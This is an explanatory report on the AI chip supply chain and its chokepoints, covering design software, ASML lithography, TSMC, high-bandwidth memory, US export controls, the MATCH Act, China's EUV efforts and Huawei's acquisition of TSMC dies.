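# Chip Factories, Firmware and Standards Bodies as Points of Control over the Spread of AI

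## How AI chips are made and where supply can be cut

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge numbers of simultaneous multiplications needed to train and run AI models. No country makes a leading one alone. Production depends on companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and at several stages only one, two or three companies can do the work. Since October 2022 the US government has used this dependence on a few companies to keep the most capable chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Some allies have adopted similar controls, China has responded with its own, and legislators and researchers have proposed building further controls into the chips themselves.

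These measures target diffusion, meaning here which countries, firms and devices obtain capable AI hardware. That is narrower than the spread of AI, since anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot that runs in another country. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, counts this hardware in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 has a peak speed about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies seldom publish exact sales, so Epoch estimates ranges. The top of most ranges is about twice the bottom, so small differences between countries or firms mean little.

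A US executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for all AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

### From design software to data centre

Nvidia, in California, designs the Blackwell chip but owns no factory. Its engineers describe the circuit in code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a layout of many billions of transistors. One program maps the code onto standard circuit blocks, another positions and wires the blocks, and others check the signal timing and compare the layout with the manufacturer's rules, which number more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometre generation. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing; a smaller number means a newer generation with denser circuits.) Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026)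 explained in *EDA Market Primer* that each program works on the output of the one before, so a designer who replaces one must redo everything after it. Manufacturers also dictate which checking software their customers use.

Nvidia's hold on chip design comes from CUDA, the programming toolkit developers use to write their AI software. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, described how CUDA ties a company's whole codebase to Nvidia hardware, even where a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. Koh puts Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre chips at around 80%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at only about three-fifths. The gap probably comes from Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres. In China, Nvidia had 34% of the AI chip market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had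 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Its machines build the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, they deposit a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into the material and clean the surface. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and print coarser features. ASML makes these too, but it has a smaller competitor, Nikon of Japan.

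A chip factory needs its other tools as much as its lithography machines, though lithography gets most of the attention. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists ASML in the top five with three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from about 2021, found that Applied Materials and Lam made 91% of the tools for one main kind of deposition and all of the tools for electrochemical coating. Two Japanese firms made 96% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist. Some of those shares have slipped. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, with figures for 2024, records Chinese gains in deposition, etching and polishing tools, while lithography remains a critical constraint for China.

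TSMC of Taiwan makes the processors for the four largest US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) both put its share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at about 73%. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected only 44% for the year, using a wider definition that includes companies making their own chips. The advanced generations of chips matter more for AI, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of their fabrication. S&P Global (2026) reported that an Intel executive told Congress that more than 90% of advanced logic production is in Taiwan. TSMC does have challengers. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead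 of TSMC.

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips set right beside the processor, so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. Samsung's share of the HBM market rose from 15% to 33% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). No Chinese company appears in that HBM ranking, though China's CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of working memory, over the same year. HBM made up about two-thirds of the chips' component cost by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

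Packaging connects the processor die, a single piece of patterned silicon, to stacks of memory. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring that allows far denser connections than an ordinary circuit board. Epoch AI judges that TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity, although SemiMedia reported that the packaging firms ASE and SPIL have taken overflow orders with their own processes. Processor dies leave fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place roughly eight weeks before shipment. A cut-off at the foundry would therefore take about four months to affect deliveries.

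The next stage, server assembly, is less concentrated. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro of the United States, and contract manufacturers in Taiwan, mount the chips in servers, and none of them has as much control over supply as TSMC. Control is concentrated again at the data centre, where five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, their share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

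| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | Source and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | over 85% together | Kundojjala and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | around 80% of high-end data-centre chips | Koh, November 2026 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | TechInsights, 2025 |
| Foundry, all chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 75%, 6%, 5% | Counterpoint Research, third quarter 2026 |
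| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% | Counterpoint Research, second quarter 2026 |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | nearly all | Epoch AI |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | 71% of AI computing power | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |

### What makes a step a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off others' access. A high market share alone does not create one. Japan makes 88% of wafer handlers, the devices that move silicon wafers, which is close to TSMC's share of advanced fabrication. But Lin points out that the technology is relatively simple and that companies in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make handlers. Few countries supply the furnaces that grow silicon crystals, but others could probably learn to make them. A ban on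 either product would raise a Chinese factory's costs for a while.

EUV machines, by contrast, are slow to replace. Even ASML can raise output only gradually, because it depends on specialised suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, as heise online reported in *Lithography systems*. A newcomer would have to reproduce those suppliers' work as well as ASML's own, which gives a ban time to work.

A government also needs legal reach over the suppliers, either because they operate on its territory or because they depend on something that comes from there, and it must be able to count the goods. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems in 2025, and an EUV machine is roughly the size of a bus. Each machine needs installation and years of maintenance. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues on these grounds that controls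 can work for chipmaking equipment but will leak for chips, which factories make by the million and smugglers can hide. Chip design software (EDA) is even harder to police, because copies can cross a border unseen. This makes it a weaker chokepoint than lithography, even though it has few suppliers and substitution is very slow. It still offers some control because vendors now sell mostly time-limited licences, so a customer who stops paying, or whom the vendor must refuse, loses lawful use of the tools.

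Scarcity changes how much a given chokepoint matters. Epoch estimates that the four big US designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. A designer short of logic dies could therefore outbid a phone maker, while one short of memory could only outbid other AI companies. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and until it ends, each stack of HBM sold to a Chinese buyer is one that an American designer does not get. The chokepoints also depend on one another. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines, so whoever controls ASML's sales also has some control over memory supply.

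### The legal tools

US export law works mainly through licences. A licence is permission to send a given item to a given buyer, granted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. BIS applies a presumption of approval to some destinations and a presumption of denial to others, and an applicant facing a presumption of denial has little chance of getting a licence. The revised chip rule of October 2023 set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for Macau or for Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Whether a chip counts as advanced depends mainly on its total processing performance, a measure of speed. The presumption also depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing-based firm is treated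 the same way as its parent.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is or how the goods will be used. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US items without a licence, which can include goods that other customers in the same country can buy freely. End-use controls require a licence for goods that would otherwise not need one, if the exporter knows they will go into, for example, a Chinese supercomputer or a factory making advanced chips. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions, and added five in 2023. Separate provisions restrict what American citizens and companies may do to help such projects, wherever the goods come from.

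None of this would stop a Taiwanese company from selling a Taiwanese-made chip to China, so the United States also uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Suppose a start-up in Shanghai designs a fast AI chip and orders it from TSMC. Even if the chip never enters the United States and the start-up used no American software, US rules cover the chip because TSMC deposits and etches its layers with machines from Applied Materials and Lam. Because the chip exceeds the performance limit and the buyer is Chinese, TSMC needs a licence from BIS to ship it from Taiwan, and BIS will presumably refuse. If TSMC defied the rule, it would risk US penalties, which can include a ban on receiving American goods. The near-monopolies in deposition matter legally as much as technically because TSMC cannot run its factories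 without American tools.

The rule covers more than BIS has the capacity to administer. In April 2026 BIS gave chip designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied countries eight more months, until 31 December, to apply for approved status with the foundries, because it needed longer to process applications. S&P Global reported that industry representatives at a congressional hearing that month backed a proposed $215 million budget increase for the bureau. Complex rules also burden companies. One company or trade group told BIS that only a few specialists could understand the October 2022 rule and that others would "over-comply", turning away lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the text.

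How much notice buyers get also affects how well controls work. BIS put the 2022 controls into force with almost no notice, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Such stockpiling later happened with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US controls closed that market.

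### Controls inside the chip and in shared standards

Export law controls chips before they reach the buyer, while several newer proposals would control them afterwards. Readers need a few technical terms to understand these proposals.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages basic functions such as power, memory and security. It sits between the hardware and the user's programs, and the chip's maker normally writes it.

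A chip with firmware signing runs only firmware that carries the chip maker's cryptographic signature. The maker signs the firmware with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key when it starts. Someone who alters the firmware cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key, so whoever holds that key decides which firmware the chip will run.

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove to a remote party which chip it is and what firmware it runs. The remote party typically sends a new random number for the chip to sign together with a record of its firmware, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.

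A standards body is an organisation where firms agree on shared technical specifications. JEDEC does this for memory, including HBM, and the IEEE for much of electronics and networking. Products from different companies work together because they follow the same specification, so it matters somewhat who may help write it.

### What the 2022 controls were meant to achieve

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its October 2022 export controls were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. According to BIS, advanced chips and supercomputers help in developing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all three. BIS also said it sought to avoid undercutting US technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade.

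CSIS, drawing on an earlier analysis by its researcher Greg Allen, says Washington wanted to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by withholding high-end chips. Washington also wanted to stop China from making its own chips by withholding design tools and chipmaking equipment, and from building that equipment by withholding Western components. The controls affect much more than weapons, because a chip that can train a model for missile design can also train a shopping assistant, and a rule based on a chip's speed restricts both uses.

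The aims also conflict. Charles Wessner, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, told Congress in April 2026 that a company that loses 20% of its revenue cuts its research by 20%, so lost sales to China could weaken the lead that the controls protect. He and his co-authors also argue that the controls drove China into an all-out effort to become self-sufficient. A defender of the controls can answer that China was seeking self-sufficiency before 2022, and that years of delay are valuable in a fast-moving field even if the delay is temporary.

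China's stock of high-end computing power, its output of advanced chips and its progress in building chipmaking machines show fairly directly whether the industrial goals are being met. The American lead in chips and models can also be measured, though less exactly. The military goal is much harder to check, because outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has but can seldom see how its armed forces use them.

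## Lithography machines: ASML and the limits on sales to China

The US effort to hold back Chinese chipmaking began with ASML's EUV machines. American officials started pressing the Dutch government to block their sale to China in 2018, four years before the broad controls of October 2022, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML says it has never sold one there. Chinese factories have instead bought many of its DUV machines, and most of the dispute since then has been over what those machines can do and who may sell or repair them.

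### Why wavelength matters

Light spreads when it meets fine detail, so the image that a lithography machine projects onto a wafer blurs, and below a certain size neighbouring lines run together. Engineers estimate that size with a short formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The "feature" is half the distance at which a pattern of lines and gaps repeats. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a wider cone carries more detail. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the design of the mask that holds the pattern, and the angle of the lighting. Engineers can lower k1, but not below 0.25 for a regular pattern printed in one exposure. In a working factory, 0.3 is a good result.

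The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k1 at 0.3, the two technologies compare as follows:

- DUV immersion: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

The wavelength of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is 14 times shorter than that of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used in immersion machines, but the features it prints are only 3.5 times smaller, because EUV optics have a much narrower aperture. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors.

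Generation names are only labels, and a "7-nanometre" chip has no 7-nanometre lines. In TSMC's version the tightest wires repeat about every 40 nanometres, so each wire is about 20 nanometres wide. EUV can print wires that narrow in a single exposure, but DUV cannot.

### Making up the difference with repeated exposures

A factory without EUV can still reach 20 nanometres by building a layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Two passes reduce 43 nanometres to about 21.

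Another version needs only one exposure to print the lines. The factory prints a set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and dissolves the original lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each line. Doing this twice gives four walls for each printed line and features of about 11 nanometres, which is in theory slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print. But the method produces only uniform parallel lines. Real circuits need breaks in those lines, and each set of breaks takes further exposures.

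Each additional pass raises costs because it adds rounds of coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. Patterning a layer in three passes also takes three times as much of the lithography machine's time as patterning it in one. Each new pattern must land within a few nanometres of the last one, or some gaps close up and others widen. If each additional pass ruined 1% of the dies, 30 additional passes would leave 74% of them working.

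TSMC first made 7-nanometre chips with DUV. China's largest foundry, SMIC, has taken DUV further. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* notes that SMIC has used ASML's DUV machines to space transistor gates more tightly than Intel does in its 18A processors, though at far higher cost than with EUV.

It is hard to establish how much more SMIC's chips cost to make. An essay from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process at 40 to 50% above that of TSMC's equivalent, and its yield (the share of dies that work) at about a third of TSMC's. The essay, which argues for tighter controls, gives no source or method for either figure. The two figures are plausible together only if the 40 to 50% refers to the cost per wafer. With a third as many good dies per wafer, each good die would then cost 4.2 to 4.5 times as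 much as TSMC's. If the 40 to 50% referred to the cost per good die, SMIC would have to process a wafer for about half of what TSMC spends, which is hard to believe of a process with more steps.

China's claimed 5-nanometre capability is disputed. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* treated the claim as disproven, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* still puts the practical limit at 7 nanometres. There is no comparable cost estimate for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, but Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* described engineers at the company's Beijing site working around the clock to expand output of 14- and 7-nanometre chips.

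Machine time may limit SMIC more than money does. CSIS puts China's public spending on its chip industry since 2014 at about $150 billion, and a foundry with that kind of support can bear costs that would ruin a commercial one. Machine time is harder to subsidise. At a third of the yield, SMIC needs three times as many lithography hours for each good die, and the additional exposures raise that further. Its output of advanced chips therefore depends heavily on how many DUV machines China has and how well they run.

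### How the restrictions grew

The Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one EUV machine to China, but let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure before the machine was delivered. No EUV machine has legally entered the country since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

Controls on DUV machines came next. The American rules of October 2022 restricted American equipment but left Dutch and Japanese firms free to sell much of theirs, so the Biden administration spent the following months persuading both governments to add restrictions of their own. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the 2000i model upwards. In October the United States extended its own rules to two older models, the 1970i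 and 1980i, when the customer was a factory making advanced chips. The Dutch government disliked having Washington license Dutch machines, and took over the licensing of those two models a year later.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) expanded the controls by creating new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. They cover foreign tools made with American technology, and also foreign tools containing an essential part, such as a chip, that nobody could have produced without American technology. Nearly every modern tool contains such a chip. The bureau also put Chinese factories and toolmakers on the Entity List with a special mark that extends the rule to foreign goods sold to them. The rules as written covered almost the whole world's equipment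 industry, but the bureau exempted exports from allies including the Netherlands and Japan and relied on those governments to apply their own controls.

Three gaps remained. First, a Chinese factory that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars may buy an older immersion machine, which can also print 7-nanometre layers in several passes if the factory's plans change or the machine is moved elsewhere. Second, ASML's engineers may still maintain much of what the company has sold in China. Without maintenance, a lithography machine soon drifts out of alignment. Third, parts are the hardest to control. Reuters found older ASML equipment for sale on a Chinese auction site as late as October 2025, and its sources described chains of intermediary companies that hide the final buyer.

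China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. Chinese factories made their 7-nanometre chips with ASML machines they had stockpiled before the limits took effect, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. Chinese customers still provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Across all types of chipmaking equipment, foreign suppliers held about 65% of the Chinese market in 2025, down from 75% in 2024, according to CSIS.

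### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt export controls equivalent to the American ones. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies instead of relying on those governments to restrict sales.

The MATCH Act's sponsors first proposed something close to a complete ban. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the spring 2026 version required the Commerce Department to identify all equipment that China could not make for itself, including immersion DUV machines, and prohibited selling or servicing it anywhere in the country. It also cut off every plant run by five Chinese companies: Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The US House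 of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) called for allies to adopt a "licensing policy of denial" for repairs at such plants.

Legislators then narrowed the bill. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* described a version that named only CXMT, YMTC and SMIC, and covered only their plants that Washington already barred from using American tools. This version still required a licence for servicing but dropped the policy of denying licence applications.

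On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate each released a draft of the annual defence bill. Both drafts included the MATCH Act in identical wording, along with two bills on AI chips. *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act gives allies 150 days to match the American controls and requires a licence for servicing at Chinese chip factories, and that the rules expire after five years. The machines named in the act include ASML's immersion DUV systems and the advanced bonding tools that join chips in a stack, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The act exempts existing plants in China, including the Samsung and SK Hynix factories, if their owners are based outside the countries of concern.

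Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the December text was softer than the original but would still stop exports of several critical tools that China is now allowed to buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The effect on servicing will depend largely on how many applications BIS approves. If the bureau approves most, Chinese factories will get repairs late and with more paperwork, and if it refuses most, the machines that China has already bought will gradually lose their value.

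As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted. The House could vote within days, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Shortly before the drafts appeared, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. But Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) had already reported that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures, and a controversy over Nvidia and suspected chip smuggling had increased support for the package.

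### The allies' objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making decisions about ASML's sales. It called the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch parliament supports the company, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on export limits through consultation.

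The United States has strong leverage in this dispute because ASML gets its light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, and depends on other American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that defied the foreign direct product rule could face fines, seizure of its assets, or the loss of its American supplies. ASML could hardly build a machine without those supplies. But the threat might work only a few times, since each use gives European and Japanese firms another reason to design American parts out of their machines.

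ASML objects on commercial and strategic grounds. An early version of the bill put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The December text leaves room for servicing licences, so the loss may be smaller. The company also told Dutch legislators that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. Beijing had already denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

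The bill's sponsors answer that the present arrangement penalises American companies without denying China much. In a summary of the bill, the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) argues that American rules are stricter than allied ones, so allied companies sell China the tools that American companies may not. It adds that a national security waiver can extend the deadline if diplomacy needs more time. The argument fairly describes the market for deposition and etching tools, where Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam, but it does not fit immersion lithography, because no American company makes the machines. For ASML, the case has to rest on denying China the capability, which is how Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican supporter, defends the bill.

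The main question here is whether a ban would simply speed up Chinese replacements, as CSIS thinks the controls in general have done. Before the controls tightened, Chinese firms supplied only 10 to 15% of the equipment that China's chipmakers bought. By 2025 they supplied 35%, including about 40% of the equipment for etching and thin-film deposition. Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency dates from 2014, as the Asia Society essay points out, but the controls gave reluctant chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese tools.

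Domestic production of lithography machines has been much slower to follow. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the rate at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML, so "mass production" overstates it. China imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024, which its own industry would take nine years to build at that rate.

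Chinese machines also lag in quality. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares the most advanced Chinese DUV machine to a 2008 ASML model meant for 32-nanometre chips, and reports that getting it below 10 nanometres would take a redesign and several more years. A ban would give Chinese lithography firms captive customers, but for some years the firms could serve only a few of them. ASML's warning that a ban could backfire is therefore more persuasive for other kinds of equipment than for its own.

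### China's own EUV machine

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, partly using components salvaged from older ASML equipment and export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Reuters relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, who said the machine was generating EUV light but had produced no working chips.

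Huawei coordinates the project's network of companies and state institutes, which involves thousands of engineers. Some recruits received identity cards in false names. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles DUV and EUV components while a camera films each desk. Since 2019, China has recruited chip experts abroad with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). ASML has found it difficult to enforce its confidentiality agreements across borders. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer over stolen trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing.

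A machine that generates EUV light can still be useless for production. The source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off the light. The machine must then collect that light with mirrors that Zeiss takes months to produce, and it must keep the tin from fouling them. Reuters' sources named optics as the prototype's chief weakness. The stage that carries the wafer has to position it to within a few nanometres, hour after hour, and the factory also needs masks and resists made for EUV.

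The resist needs a fixed dose of energy, so a dimmer source means a longer exposure. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, presented a separate EUV source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gave its power as 15 watts and put mass production three to five years away. ASML aimed for about 250 watts in its first production machines. At 15 watts each exposure would take roughly 17 times as long, and a factory would need many such machines to match the output of one of ASML's.

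Some specialists suspect that these announcements have a political purpose. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in Seoul, said Beijing may want to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He recalled that a Chinese DUV machine had caused a stir some years ago, but as far as he knew, no factory had ever used it for mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to a domestic motive, saying that state-funded projects have to show results to keep their funding.

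Forecasts of China's progress differ partly because they refer to different achievements. According to Reuters, the government wants the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The experts Jo consulted doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within a decade. A laboratory could make a handful of chips by 2030 and still be years from supplying a factory. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its EUV machines first produced commercial chips in 2019. China should need less time because, as the former ASML engineer Jeff Koch told Reuters, it knows that the technology works and has machines to copy. But as of August 2026, a year and a half after the Shenzhen prototype first produced light, James still described it as having made no chips.

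## Huawei's supply of processors and memory

Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, is also the country's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. To make them, it needs processor dies from an advanced foundry and, for most Ascend models, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and restricted HBM sales to all of China at the end of 2024. Huawei still obtained millions of TSMC dies through another customer, and it stockpiled HBM before the restriction took effect.

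### The 2020 cut-off and Huawei's phones

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which restricted its American suppliers but not TSMC. Huawei's chip unit designed phone processors in China, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and the finished chips contained too little American content for US export law to apply. In May 2020 BIS ended this arrangement with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. The rule covered chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. In August BIS extended it to other companies' designs, so that Huawei could not buy standard processors instead. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to Huawei in mid-September.

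Huawei sold about 240 million phones in 2019 and briefly led the world market in 2020. In 2021 it sold roughly 35 million, and its revenue fell by 29%. Part of the drop in phone sales came from the sale of its budget brand, Honor, which Huawei gave up because it could no longer get the chips.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor of its own design. TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. Huawei's last TSMC-made phone processor, from 2020, was a 5-nanometre chip. The cut-off had therefore kept Huawei from launching a new advanced phone processor for about three years, and the new one was a manufacturing generation behind the 2020 chip.

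AI chips were harder for SMIC to make than phone chips because their dies are much larger. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so the share of working dies drops exponentially as the dies get bigger. The die in Huawei's main AI chips of 2024 and 2025 has about six times the area of the Mate 60 Pro's processor. If 80% of the phone dies work, only about 26% of dies six times as large will (0.8⁶). SMIC could also earn more from a wafer of phone chips, so it gave the Ascend AI chips little of its capacity at first.

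### How TSMC's dies reached the Ascend chips

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 until the 2020 cut-off. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a later model, the 910B, and found a TSMC-made die. TSMC had made dies of matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department and suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

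TechInsights later examined the 910C, which joins two such dies in one package. It found TSMC dies there too, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both Korean companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.

The teardowns show where the dies came from but not how many there were. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. An earlier CSIS paper had attributed that figure to unnamed government officials. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that the chips had probably ended up with Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the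 chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies. None of these sources published shipping records.

The higher figure fits the sales estimates in the same study. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. SMIC supplied some of these, packaging ruins additional dies, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026. A stock of nearly 3 million dies is therefore plausible, but the same analysts produced both sets of numbers, so the comparison is only a consistency check.

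In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or finer to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it added 14 entities in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List, including Sophgo. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle an American investigation. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

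Diversion may have continued after the Sophgo case. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make its networking switches and a data-centre processor, the latter on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Neither is an AI chip, but each wafer TSMC makes for them frees capacity at SMIC for Ascend dies. Legal orders to TSMC have the same effect. In 2025 TSMC was still making processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, two other Chinese phone makers, so SMIC did not have to.

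### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry can make a controlled AI chip without knowing it. The customer supplies the design and states what the chip can do, and the contract may forbid the foundry from studying the design file. Even if the foundry does study the file, it may struggle to work out the chip's performance. The customer may also have another company package several dies together into a much faster product.

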